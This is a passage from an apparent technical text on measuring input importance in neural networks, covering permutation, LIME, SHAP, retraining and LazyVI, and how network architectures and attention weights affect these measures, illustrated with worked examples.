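With only four data points, one can try every replacement. Each point can receive an input's value from any of the three other points, which makes 12 replacements per input. The table gives the squared errors, again assuming that the true values equal the original outputs:

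| Point | Errors after replacing x1 | Errors after replacing x2 | Errors after replacing x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| B | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 4, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| C | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 4, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| D | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Mean | 4/12 = 0.33 | 20/12 = 1.67 | 0 |

At B, for example, replacing x2 = 1 with C's value of −1 changes the output from 1 to −1, a squared error of 4. The score of x3 is zero because every replacement swaps one 0 for another. An ordinary shuffle leaves some values in place, so the average over all shuffles of these four points is slightly lower, at 0.25 and 1.25. The difference disappears in large datasets.

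Small noise ranked x1 first, but shuffling ranks x2 first, with a score five times that of x1. The slope for x1 at B is 2, but the output flattens once x1 has moved by 0.5, so moving x1 by a whole unit changes the output by only 1. Shuffling changes an input by as much as it varies in the data, so it accounts for this flattening.

### Local surrogate models

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, explains one prediction with a simpler model. It generates altered copies of the input, runs the network on them, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a model such as a linear regression to the results. The regression's coefficients serve as the inputs' importances.

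The fitted slope depends on how far the copies are from the original. If x1 at point B takes the values −0.1, 0 and 0.1, the outputs are 0.8, 1 and 1.2, and the slope is 2, the same as the derivative. If it takes the values −1, 0 and 1, the outputs are 0, 1 and 2, and the slope is 1, which is equally correct for this wider neighbourhood.

Hooker and Mentch write that LIME avoids extrapolation because it examines the model close to the data. This is true only for small neighbourhoods, since wide ones can contain the same unrealistic combinations of input values as a shuffled dataset.

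### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies them to predictions. The calculation starts with every input at its baseline value, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and credits each input with the resulting change in output. Because the credit depends on the order, an input's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders.

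For the example network at (1, 1, 0) with an all-zero baseline, switching x3 changes nothing, so only the order of x1 and x2 matters:

| Order | Outputs along the way | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 | Credit to x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 before x2 | 0, 0, 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| x2 before x1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The values add up to 2, the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. Integrated gradients gave (0, 2, 0) for the same input and baseline. Its straight line stays where both hidden units are active and x1 has no effect on the output, but one of the orders passes through (0, 1, 0), where only unit 1 is active and x1 does have an effect.

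As with integrated gradients, x3 gets zero only because its value equals its baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0, −1), the Shapley values would be 0.67, 1.17 and 0.17.

Many orders share the same intermediate steps, so the usual formula sums over coalitions, which are sets of inputs that have already switched. For p inputs,

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × ( f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) )

Here S runs over all coalitions without input i, and f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. A network with p inputs has 2^p coalitions, which is 8 for three inputs and over a million for 20. Software therefore usually samples coalitions or orders, which adds random error.

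SHAP often replaces the single baseline with an average over many data points. For (1, 1, 0), averaging over A to D again gives 0.5, 1.5 and 0. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a partial dependence plot uses the same averaging, so SHAP also runs the network on combinations of inputs that the data may not contain.

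### Retraining without an input

Leave-one-covariate-out gives a different result on the example network. On the four data points the output always equals x2, so a network trained without x1 or x3 can still make no errors, even though the example network responds to x1. Without x2, B and C look identical, although their true values are 1 and −1. The best prediction for both is 0, which gives a mean squared error of 0.5 over the four points. The importances of x1, x2 and x3 are therefore 0, 0.5 and 0.

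Stepwise selection retrains the network repeatedly, removing or adding one input at a time. Backward elimination removes the input whose absence raises the error least, then retrains without each remaining input in turn to choose the next one to remove. Forward addition starts with no inputs and adds the most useful one at each step. Pizarroso and colleagues warn that the results can depend on the order of the steps and on each network's starting conditions. Two networks trained on identical data from different random weights also have slightly different errors, so a small difference in error between two networks is weak evidence of an input's importance unless the training is repeated.

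### Counting runs and trainings

The table compares the computation each method needs for 20 inputs and 1,000 data points. A run is one forward pass for one data point. The numbers of quantiles, values and samples are only examples.

| Method | Cost for p inputs and N points | With p = 20, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lek's profiles (5 quantiles, 12 values) | 60p runs | 1,200 runs |
| Noise, or one shuffle of each input | (p + 1)N runs | 21,000 runs |
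| Partial dependence (12 values) | 12pN runs | 240,000 runs |
| LIME (5,000 samples) | 5,000 runs per prediction | 5 million runs for all points |
| Exact Shapley values, one baseline | 2^p runs per prediction | about 1 billion runs for all points |
| Leave-one-covariate-out | p + 1 trainings | 21 trainings |
| Complete stepwise selection | p(p + 1)/2 trainings | 210 trainings |
| Shapley values by retraining | 2^p trainings | about 1 million trainings |

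Doubling the number of inputs from 20 to 40 roughly doubles the computation needed for shuffling, but it raises the number of coalitions from about a million to about a trillion. Training a network once also takes much more computation than running it once. Going through 1,000 data points 100 times takes 100,000 forward passes and 100,000 backward passes, so training 21 times takes about 4 million passes.

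### Combinations that the data never contained

Hooker and Mentch object to every method that changes one input and leaves the others alone. If two inputs are strongly correlated, shuffling one of them creates combinations unlike any in the training data. In their example, a model with inputs for sex and pregnancy has to make predictions for pregnant men. The training data doesn't constrain these predictions, but they still affect the measured importance. A later version of their paper, with Zhou as a third author, is titled *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*.

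They tested this on simulated data with a known linear formula. The ten inputs ranged from 0 to 1, and the first five had a coefficient of 1. When all the inputs were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for linear models, random forests and networks with 20 hidden units. When x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9, it still ranked the inputs correctly for linear models, but for forests and networks it ranked these two above the other inputs with a coefficient of 1, and often above an input with a coefficient of 1.2.

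To see why, Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data where the outcome depended only on x1, and x2 was correlated with x1. The networks agreed where there were data and disagreed increasingly outside that region. Shuffling x2 moves points into the region of disagreement, where erratic predictions raise the error and make x2 look important even though it is irrelevant. In another simulation, larger samples removed this inflated importance when the correlation was weak but not when it was strong.

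Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-input experiment and found inflated scores in random forests but not in their neural network. The network's mean squared error was about 0.01, the variance of the noise in the data, so it had learned the formula almost exactly. A model that learns a linear formula this well also makes good predictions outside the data. Whether correlation inflates the scores therefore depends on how the particular network extrapolates.

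Borgonovo and colleagues take the importance of x1 to be 0.033 when the inputs have a correlation of 0.9, compared with 0.167 when they are independent. The lower figure measures only the information that x1 adds to the other inputs. The gap is not an extrapolation error, because shuffling x1 in the exact formula gives 0.167 in both cases.

SHAP can produce stranger results. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with interactions to Boston house prices, and it predicted new prices better than their network or random forest did. For a house with a predicted price of $6,000, the SHAP value of the property tax rate was $448,000. The calculation had used predictions as low as −$1 million. A model that is accurate on ordinary data can thus still make absurd predictions for unusual combinations of inputs.

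Their neural network was less affected. Shuffling and restricted shuffling gave the same four most important inputs, although the score for access to highways was about four times as high with shuffling as with restricted shuffling. Part of that difference would occur even with a perfect model, because access to highways and the tax rate are closely related in these data.

Replacing an input's values can create combinations that don't occur in the data even when the inputs are uncorrelated. In the example network's data, x1 and x2 have a correlation of exactly zero, but at least one of them is always 0. x1 makes no difference on the combinations that occur in the data. Its importance of 0.33 came entirely from four replacements that created points such as (1, 1, 0), where neither x1 nor x2 is 0.

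### Conditional permutation and grouping

Conditional permutation shuffles only the part of an input that the other inputs cannot predict. One version predicts the input from the others, shuffles the prediction errors across the data and adds them back to the predictions. If x1 duplicates x2, the prediction errors are all zero, so shuffling them changes nothing and x1 gets an importance of zero.

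This version can still produce impossible values, for instance when a large error is added to a prediction near the top of the range. Borgonovo and colleagues first convert each input to a normal distribution by rank, shuffle the errors on that scale, and convert back, which keeps every value within its observed range. They prove that the new points have the right distribution if a Gaussian copula describes the inputs, meaning that the converted inputs are jointly normal. In the ten-input simulation, the method gave results close to the expected 0.033 for both the linear model and the network.

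The assumption matters on real data. For the Boston regression, ordinary shuffling gave the share of land zoned for large plots an importance of about 220, more than twice the variance of the prices. The new method gave 0.72, while an alternative that uses *knockoffs*, synthetic copies of the inputs that preserve their correlations, gave 54. In theory both should estimate the same quantity, so at least one of them is inaccurate here.

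The method that shuffles prediction errors also fails on the example network. The average of x1 is 0 for every value of x2, so the best prediction of x1 is always 0 and the errors equal the values of x1. Shuffling the errors is therefore the same as shuffling x1, and the importance is again 0.33. Exchanging x1 only between points with the same x2 would work, because A and D could exchange values, both outputs would stay at 0, and the importance would be 0. But in larger datasets with many continuous inputs, few points match exactly.

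Accumulated local effects plots, by Apley and Zhu, are an alternative to partial dependence curves. They divide an input's range into small intervals, move each data point only to the ends of its own interval, and add up the average changes in the output. Borgonovo and colleagues tried to turn these plots into importance scores but found the scores sensitive to the choice of intervals.

Measuring related inputs as a group avoids having to divide importance between them. In the earlier example with duplicate inputs, shuffling x1 alone raised the errors of three perfect models by 8, 0 and 2. Shuffling both inputs together, so that each pair stays intact, raises the error by 8 in all three. This result doesn't depend on which of the models training produced, but it also doesn't show how any of them uses the two copies. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or shuffling pairs jointly and then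 retraining, because the joint importance can't be worked out from the individual scores. The user still has to decide which inputs belong together and, in images and text, what counts as a single input.

### What retraining solves and what it hides

Retraining avoids extrapolation because each network makes predictions only for the kind of data it learned from. Hooker and Mentch compared four remedies: conditional permutation, dropping an input and retraining, shuffling it and retraining, and replacing it with conditional values and retraining. All four ranked the inputs in much the same order, so conditional permutation lowers the scores of correlated inputs just as retraining does. Shuffling an input before retraining gives the new model as many inputs as the old one, which makes the comparison between them fairer.

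Retraining without an input, rather than changing it in the trained model, can change the ranking of inputs. *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks* (Gao, Stevens and colleagues, 2022) simulates the formula 1.5x1 + 1.2x2 + x3 plus noise, where each input has variance 1 and only x1 and x2 are correlated. Replacing an input by its mean in the trained model gives importances equal to the squared coefficients: 2.25, 1.44 and 1. Retraining multiplies the first two importances by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between x1 and x2. At ρ = 0.9, the importances become 0.43, 0.27 and 1, so x3 moves from last place to first.

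But retraining can make important information look useless. When Gao and colleagues removed random pixels from images of digits and retrained a network, its accuracy stayed fairly high until about 75% of the pixels were gone. Any single pixel would therefore get an importance score near zero, even though the pixels together determine the answer.

Shapley values by retraining address this by comparing networks trained on every possible subset of the inputs. Suppose again that x1 and x2 are identical and the outcome is 2x1, which has a variance of 4. Either input alone explains all of this variance, so each gets a Shapley value of 2, whereas leaving out one at a time gives both 0. This requires training 2^p networks, as listed in the cost table.

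### LazyVI

Gao and colleagues developed LazyVI to estimate the result of retraining without training a new network from scratch. It assumes that the retrained network's weights would be close to the original ones, so that a linear approximation describes the effect of changing them. If θ is the list of trained weights and ω a small change to them, then

f(x; θ + ω) ≈ f(x; θ) + ω · ∇f(x; θ)

The gradient here is with respect to the weights, not the inputs. The method has five steps:

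1. Train the network once on all the inputs.
2. Replace the input in question by its mean at every data point, and record the errors that the trained network now makes.
3. Compute the gradient with respect to the weights at every altered data point.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the errors from the gradients, with a penalty λ on large coefficients. The coefficients are the weight changes ω.
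5. Add ω to the weights and measure the error on separate data. The importance is the rise over the original network's error.

Suppose x2 duplicates x1, both have mean 0 and variance 1, the true value is 2x1, and the trained model is w1x1 + w2x2 with both weights equal to 1. Replacing x1 by 0 leaves the prediction x2, which is too small by x2, so the mean squared error is 1. The gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights is then (0, x2), and the penalised regression increases w2 by 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.1, w2 becomes 1.91 and the error falls to about 0.008, close to the 0 that retraining would give, whereas ordinary shuffling of x1 gives an error of 2.

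For squared error, step 4 only requires solving a system of linear equations. In one simulation by Gao and colleagues with four inputs, LazyVI took 0.6 seconds, including the choice of λ, and retraining took 7.5. When they removed groups of inputs from a network that predicted rainfall from 220 sea temperatures, LazyVI took 1.8 seconds and retraining took 3.2.

*Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (Singh, Pennella and colleagues, July 2026) extended the method to networks that choose between two classes and turned it into a significance test. In simulations with nine relevant inputs and one irrelevant one, the test detected each relevant input at least 96% of the time and wrongly flagged the irrelevant one about 5% of the time, as intended. A rival test for deep networks took about five times as long and detected four of the nine relevant inputs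 less than 20% of the time when their effects were nonlinear. The simulated inputs were independent, so these results don't show how well the test handles correlated inputs, where retraining matters most.

Singh and colleagues also applied LazyVI to images of the digits 8 and 9, removing whole regions because neighbouring pixels are highly correlated. For the bottom half of the image, retraining gave an importance of 0.075, LazyVI 0.129 and replacement by the mean 1.050. Compared with retraining, LazyVI overestimated the importance by a factor of 1.7 and mean replacement by a factor of 14. The paper reports conflicting LazyVI scores for the top half, a significant 0.034 in one paragraph and a non-significant 0.005 in the next, so its significance results for the images need checking.

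It is also doubtful that LazyVI saved time in this experiment. Singh and colleagues report that the final LazyVI fit was about 2 to 4 times faster than retraining, taking roughly 4.5 seconds rather than 11 to 25. But this excludes the 30 preliminary fits needed to choose λ. Even if each took only a quarter as long as the final fit, LazyVI would have been slower than retraining. They suggest that starting each fit from an earlier solution would speed this up.

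LazyVI is less general than retraining. It needs the gradient with respect to every weight, so it does not apply to random forests, as *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency* (2025) notes. One way to compute LazyVI uses a matrix with a row and a column for every data point, which would have 250 billion entries for 500,000 people. Singh and colleagues developed their method for fully connected networks and leave convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers to future work. Gao and colleagues tried a related shortcut on a convolutional network, starting from the trained weights and taking a single training step on the altered data. This matched full retraining closely and was five times faster, but they have no theoretical guarantee that it will do so elsewhere.

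## What convolution, recurrence, attention and normalisation do to each method

Singh and colleagues limit their version of LazyVI to fully connected networks, which is not unusual. Many methods that use a network's internals depend on properties of the MLP that other designs lack. In an MLP, for example, each first-layer weight belongs to one input and each connection has a fixed strength. In their lecture slides *Post-hoc Methods for Neural Networks*, Anand and Lindauer say that depth and nonlinearity make networks hard to interpret, and that each field of application has developed its own approaches. Convolution, recurrence, attention and normalisation create more specific problems.

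### Depth and gates

Extra layers add hidden units to every path from input to output. A gate multiplies one signal by another, usually a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the same inputs.

Depth alone leaves Olden's index computable, although the index treats every unit as active. Gates are a bigger problem. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, give the formula for a layer of a highway network, an early gated design:

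y = f(x)·t(x) + x·(1 − t(x))

The layer passes x on unchanged when the gate t(x) is near 0 and replaces x with f(x) when t(x) is near 1, so the strength of each path depends on x.

A smaller example shows how this affects a weight-based index. Let y = x1·σ(10·x2), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The strength of the connection from x1 to the output is almost 1 at x2 = 1, 0.5 at x2 = 0 and almost 0 at x2 = −1, so no single number describes it. x2 acts only by changing that strength, and the formula for Olden's index has no term for such an effect. The slopes are still easy to compute. At x1 = 3 and x2 = 0, they are 0.5 for x1 and 3 × 10 × 0.25 = 7.5 for x2.

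### Several outputs

A classifier usually outputs one score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the weights that produce the scores are partly arbitrary.

Suppose a hidden unit has weights of 1 to class 1 and 0 to class 2, and an input has a weight of 2 into this unit. Olden's index for the input is 2 for class 1 and 0 for class 2. If we add 5 to both output weights, both scores rise by the same amount at every data point, so the network makes the same predictions, but the indices become 12 and 10. The slopes of the two scores with respect to the input change in the same way wherever the unit is active. Differentiating a score instead of a probability avoids saturation but introduces this ambiguity.

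Using the difference between two class scores removes the ambiguity, because the input's index for class 1 minus class 2 is 2 in both versions. *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (Sawaya, 2025) differentiates the third class's score minus the first's in a classification experiment. The result shows which inputs favour one class over another, but the user has to choose the pair of classes. Permutation importance and retraining don't require this choice, because they use a single error measure that covers all the outputs.

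### Weights that serve many inputs

A convolutional layer slides a filter, a short list of weights, along an image or a series and computes one weighted sum at each position. The same weights apply at every position, so no weight is specific to a single input.

Take five inputs in a row and the filter (1, −1). The hidden units compute ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x3), ReLU(x3 − x4) and ReLU(x4 − x5), and the output adds them up. One can write this as an ordinary layer in which most weights are zero, and then both of the classic indices are computable:

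| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olden's index | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Garson's index | 12.5% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Slopes at (0, 1, 5, 2, 3) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The three inputs in the middle tie on both indices because the filter passes over each of them in the same way. Any other filter would produce the same kind of tie, as long as the output gives every position equal weight, as it does in networks that average over positions before the last layer. On a large image, the indices would only separate the pixels near the border from the rest. The slopes differ between positions because they depend on which hidden units are active. The basic relevance rules apply unchanged to a convolution because it is a weighted sum.

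A recurrent layer processes a series one time step at a time, using the same weights at each step to combine the new value with a hidden state from the step before. Written out over all the steps, it is a deep feed-forward network with shared weights:

hₜ = tanh(a·hₜ₋₁ + b·xₜ)

The path from xₜ to the final state h_T has the weight b·a^(T − t). With three steps, b = 1 and a = 0.5, the three values get weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the index ranks them only by how recent they are. With a = 1.1 and 100 steps, the earliest value gets 1.1⁹⁹, or about 12,500, even though the final state cannot change by more than 2. A user can add up the path weights to get one score for the whole series, but that score describes the effect of raising every value at once. The LSTM, a widely used recurrent design, also has gates, so its paths have no fixed weights.

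### Normalisation

Batch normalisation takes each unit's weighted sum, subtracts its mean over the data, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. At prediction time it uses a mean and standard deviation stored during training. Layer normalisation instead computes the mean and standard deviation across all the units in a layer, separately for each data point.

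Suppose that the example network has batch normalisation before its ReLUs, with a scale of 1 and no shift. The weighted sums of unit 1 at the four data points are 2, 1, −1 and −2, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.58, and those of unit 2 have the same mean and standard deviation. If we multiply the three weights into unit 1 by 10, its standard deviation also rises by a factor of 10, and the division cancels the change exactly. The network computes the same function, but Olden's index does not stay the same:

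| Weights used for Olden's index | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Weights into unit 1 multiplied by 10 | 18 | 11 | 9 |
| Either version, after dividing by the standard deviations | 0 | 1.26 | 0 |

Olden's index passed the earlier rescaling test for ReLU units because a smaller output weight offset the larger incoming ones. With normalisation, the later weights stay the same, so nothing in the product cancels the factor of 10.

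The last row of the table shows the remedy. At prediction time, batch normalisation multiplies each weighted sum by a fixed number and adds another, so one can merge it into the preceding weights and biases and compute the index on the merged network. This doesn't work for layer normalisation, because its divisor changes from one data point to the next.

Slopes remain correct with both kinds of normalisation, although layer normalisation stops gradient × input scores from adding up to the output, as shown in the chapter on relevance propagation. Permutation importance also works if the software is in prediction mode. In training mode, batch normalisation computes its mean and variance from the current batch, so shuffling one input could also change how the network scales everything else.

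### Skip connections

A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, y = x + f(x), so a signal can pass through the block or bypass it. Residual networks consist of many such blocks in a row.

Each block doubles the number of routes through the network, as Veit and colleagues show by expanding the formula. Three blocks give 8 routes, 12 give 4,096, and the 54 blocks of their main test network give about 18 quadrillion. Transformers also have skip connections. López-García, Bote-Curiel and colleagues (2026), in *TabOmics*, describe a transformer for very wide tables, with 12 blocks and three skip connections in each. It has 2³⁶ routes, or about 69 billion, but only 7.3 million parameters.

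An index can be computed without tracing each route separately. If every block multiplied its input by a, the product (1 + a)¹² would add up all 4,096 routes at once. But the result depends heavily on a: it is about 130 for a = 0.5 and 531,441 for a = 2, and the routes that contribute most pass through about 4 blocks in the first case and 8 in the second. If normalisation follows the weights inside each block, the size of those weights is arbitrary, so whether the index puts most of its total on long or short routes could be arbitrary too. Garson's index has a related difficulty, since its shares would have to compare the fixed strength of the skip connection with weights of arbitrary size.

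Veit and colleagues found that more than 95% of routes in the 54-block network pass through 19 to 35 blocks. But during training, the gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it passed through, and routes longer than about 20 blocks contributed hardly any of it. An index that multiplies raw weights and gives long routes the most credit would therefore describe parts of the network that barely affect its training.

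The same paper reports that deleting any one layer from a trained VGG, a network without skip connections, reduced its accuracy to chance. In the residual network, most blocks could be deleted one at a time without a noticeable loss. The routes through the residual network can substitute for one another, so following a single path from input to output, as readers of interpretation diagrams do, reveals little about such a network.

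Only slopes add up exactly across the routes. A later block applies a nonlinear function to the sum of everything that reaches it, and the output does not split into one part per route. *On residual network depth* (2025) mentions a recent framework, Jet Expansions, that does decompose the computation into a sum of paths.

### Embeddings

An embedding replaces one input with a list of numbers. In a language model, each token (a word or part of a word) selects a row from a learned table.

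This selection does not multiply an input value by a weight. Treating each vocabulary entry as a separate yes-or-no input restores the multiplication, but a weight-based index would then give "good" the same score in every sentence and at every position. If the user combines the derivatives for each word into one score, that score does vary with the context.

An embedding layer in a tabular network can apply the same weights to every input, so an importance index computed from first-layer weights cannot distinguish between them. TabOmics, for example, uses a single linear layer to convert each input's value into a list of 192 numbers. The network then adds a different vector, derived from random numbers, to each list, and only these vectors distinguish the inputs. On a table of 20,000 genes, the index would assign every gene the same importance, 0.005% of the total.

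### Attention

An attention layer takes a weighted average of vectors from many positions, computing the weights by applying a softmax to their matching scores.

In a minimal example of attention, two positions hold the numbers x1 and x2, and each number also serves as its own matching score. The output is y = p1x1 + p2x2, where p1 and p2 are the softmax of x1 and x2. The attention weights p1 and p2 are 0.5 and 0.5 at (0, 0), 0.88 and 0.12 at (2, 0), and 0.12 and 0.88 at (0, 2). They take the place of the fixed weights in an MLP but change with the input, so the path from x1 to the output has no fixed weight that Olden's or Garson's index could use.

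Attention weights can be misleading as importance scores, even though they are available after one run of the network, are positive and add up to 1. At (2, 0), x2 has an attention weight of 0.12, but the slopes are 1.09 for x1 and −0.09 for x2. Raising x2 a little lowers the output because it draws attention away from the larger number.

### The dispute over attention weights

Jain and Wallace challenged the practice in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They compared the attention weights of text classifiers with the gradient and with the change in output after leaving out one word. They also shuffled the weights to see whether the output stayed nearly the same, and searched for the set of weights that differed most from the original while still giving nearly the same output. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), the attention weights did not correlate consistently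 with either measure, and many alternative sets of weights gave similar outputs.

The mismatch with the gradient probably arises because the vector at each position already contains information from other words when attention is applied. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), the debate mostly concerned simple classifiers that run an LSTM over the sentence in both directions before a single attention step, so a large weight on the fifth position is not necessarily a large weight on the fifth word. The shift of attention from one input to another cannot explain the mismatch Jain and Wallace found, because they held the attention weights fixed when they computed the gradient. In the two-number example, this would give slopes of 0.88 and 0.12, the same as the attention weights.

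The alternative weights are harder to interpret. If two positions hold the same vector, moving attention from one to the other cannot change the output, but the network may still have relied on the weights it computed. The same problem arises with duplicate inputs, where several different models predict equally well.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room*, they argued that such results do not rule out attention as an explanation, and they proposed four tests of whether it can serve as one in a given case. In one test, they trained networks to find alternative attention weights and succeeded, which suggests that attention is not always a faithful explanation. Like Jain and Wallace, they had found failures, but the two pairs disagreed about how much those failures imply.

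Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers and recorded the effect on the predictions. Larger weights tended to have larger effects, but in many cases ranking the weights by gradients predicted the effects better than ranking them by size. They concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance and "by no means a fail-safe" one.

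Later studies also question whether attention weights can serve as explanations. *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (2021) compared attention weights with two gradient-based measures on 10,000 test images and found only weak agreement in most cases. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) asked whether showing people the attention weights would increase their trust in a model on tasks where the weights do match other measures. They concluded that attention cannot serve as an explanation, although a study of human trust does not test whether the weights are right.

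The question is harder for a transformer than for the classifiers of 2019. TabOmics has 12 blocks, each with six attention calculations (heads), so every row of data produces 72 sets of attention weights between its inputs, and someone has to choose among these sets or average them. From the second block onwards, each vector also contains information from other positions, so the problem with the fifth word applies to nearly all the weights.

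Attention weights may still be useful, but a user needs evidence that they track importance in the network being studied. Much of the recent search for such evidence concerns tabular networks, where the older weight-based indices fail completely.

### Networks that take the training data as input

TabPFN is a transformer that makes predictions for tables it wasn't trained on. Its developers train it once, on artificial datasets. A user then gives it a new table's labelled training rows and the rows to predict, and it returns the predictions in a single run. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) defines such a network as a function of two arguments, an input and a whole dataset.

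TabPFN's weights are therefore the same whether the table describes bicycle rentals or tumours. Any index computed from the weights alone would give both tables the same scores, so it cannot rank the inputs of either. The information about which inputs matter is in the training rows.

*Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues, 2024) adapts several existing methods to this design. Leave-one-covariate-out benefits most. The user deletes a column from both the training rows and the rows to predict, runs the network again and compares the errors. With 20 inputs, this takes 21 runs instead of 21 trainings, and it doesn't need an approximation like LazyVI's.

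Shapley values by retraining become practical for the same reason. The usual SHAP calculation keeps the trained model and fills in the missing inputs from other data points, whereas Rundel and colleagues delete the missing inputs and run the network again. They estimate the computation required by counting the pairs of rows that attention compares. With 1,000 training rows, 1,000 rows to predict, 100 coalitions and 10 fill-in samples, their formulas give about 1 billion pairs for the usual calculation and 200 million for theirs. But the two calculations measure different things, and their results can differ widely when one input duplicates another.

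The same choice arises with shuffling. Shuffling a column only in the rows to predict breaks a relationship that the network has learned from the training rows, so it measures how much the predictions rely on that column. Shuffling it in the training rows as well removes the relationship before the network can learn it, which is closer to retraining.

Gradients also work, and Rundel and colleagues include them in their software. The training rows are inputs too, so one can differentiate the error with respect to each one to find which rows the predictions are most sensitive to.

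*Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) builds the calculation of Shapley values into a tabular foundation model, which makes explanations available almost at once, but only for networks built this way. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses TabPFN to explain any other model by estimating the many conditional averages that Shapley values require. ExplainerPFN estimates importance without direct access to the model being explained. Such an estimate cannot distinguish models that make the same predictions but rely differently on duplicate inputs.

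Attention weights need the least computation of the options for tables with thousands of columns, where leaving out one column at a time takes thousands of runs. They were no help with the original TabPFN because each token stood for a whole row, so attention linked rows, not columns. The second version also has attention between columns, but by default it groups inputs, adds new ones or drops some. Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues (2025) had to switch these steps off in *TabPFN-Wide* so that each token would correspond to one input.

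They then averaged the attention between the outcome's token and each input's token. López-García and colleagues use nearly the same formula in TabOmics:

sⱼ = (1/LHM) Σₗ Σₕ Σᵣ aⱼ(l, h, r)

Here aⱼ(l, h, r) is the attention weight from the outcome's token to input j in block l, head h and row r. The sums run over L blocks, H heads and M rows. TabPFN-Wide averages over all rows, while TabOmics averages only over the rows to predict.

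As with Garson's index, the inputs share a limited total. The weights in each row add up to 1, including the outcome's attention to itself, so even a table of pure noise would produce a ranking. Averaging over blocks also combines different attention patterns. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) examined TabPFN on data with two informative inputs and many random ones. In layer 3, attention went mainly to the outcome. In the middle layers it first spread across the inputs and then concentrated on the two informative ones, where it was still focused in the last layer, layer 12.

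The attention scores do well on simple problems. On artificial tables with a few informative inputs among many irrelevant ones, Kolberg and colleagues found that TabPFN-Wide's scores identified the informative inputs about as reliably as a random forest's importances, and TabOmics performed similarly to TabPFN-Wide. But the tables for TabOmics contained no redundant inputs, whereas real genes are often strongly correlated. For breast cancer, nine of the ten genes with the highest attention in TabPFN-Wide had a published link to the disease, but for a type of brain tumour only one did. Kolberg and colleagues advise caution with real biomedical data, and López-García and colleagues cite the 2019 dispute as their reason for testing the scores.

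Some tabular networks also use only part of the table. TabPFN-3.5 averages several runs, each of which processes at most 768 inputs, according to López-García and colleagues. Eight runs cover at most 6,144 inputs, so in a table of 20,000 genes, nearly 14,000 have no influence on the predictions. Shuffling any of those genes would give an importance of exactly zero, whether or not the gene is related to the outcome. In their comparison, eight runs left out some inputs on 29 of 46 tasks.

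### A guarantee that needs a dense first layer

Recent theory can have the same limits as the old indices. Sawaya's method selects inputs by their gradients and comes with a guarantee about the false discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant inputs among those selected. It works as follows:

1. Split the data into two halves and train a separate network on each.
2. In each network, add up the slopes for every input over the data points.
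3. Give each input a score whose size is, for example, the smaller of its two absolute sums. The score is positive if the sums have the same sign and negative otherwise.
4. Find the lowest cutoff at which the number of scores below minus the cutoff is at most, say, 10% of the number above the cutoff. Select the inputs above it.

An irrelevant input is equally likely to get a positive or a negative score, so the number of very negative scores estimates how many irrelevant inputs have very positive ones. If 40 inputs score above 2 and 3 score below −2, the estimated share of false discoveries at that cutoff is 3/40, or 7.5%.

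The guarantee covers networks of any depth, including those with convolution, recurrence, attention or skip connections, but only if the first layer is fully connected. The proof works by rotating the data, which mixes the inputs without changing the relevant combinations, and rotating the first-layer weights to match. Every weighted sum stays the same, so training proceeds identically. The random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so the slopes of irrelevant inputs are too, which is why their scores are equally likely to be positive or negative. The proof fails for a convolutional first layer because the rotated weights would no longer be one small filter repeated at every position.

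Sawaya tested a convolutional network, an LSTM and a transformer, but put a dense layer in front of each. The convolutional filters therefore processed mixtures of all the inputs instead of groups of neighbouring inputs. With 500 inputs and 2,000 data points, the convolutional network found 99.8% of the relevant inputs, and 9.4% of the inputs it selected were irrelevant. With 500 data points, it found only 5.7% of the relevant inputs. Sawaya acknowledges that the dense layer prevents the method from using the spatial structure of images or the order of words.

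Two other restrictions apply even to an MLP. The theory excludes inputs with discrete values and some patterns of correlation. Step 2 also adds up positive and negative slopes, which can cancel out, so an input with a symmetric effect, such as X1 in Y = X1² − 0.5·X2, can score close to zero however important it is.

### What counts as one input, and how to remove it

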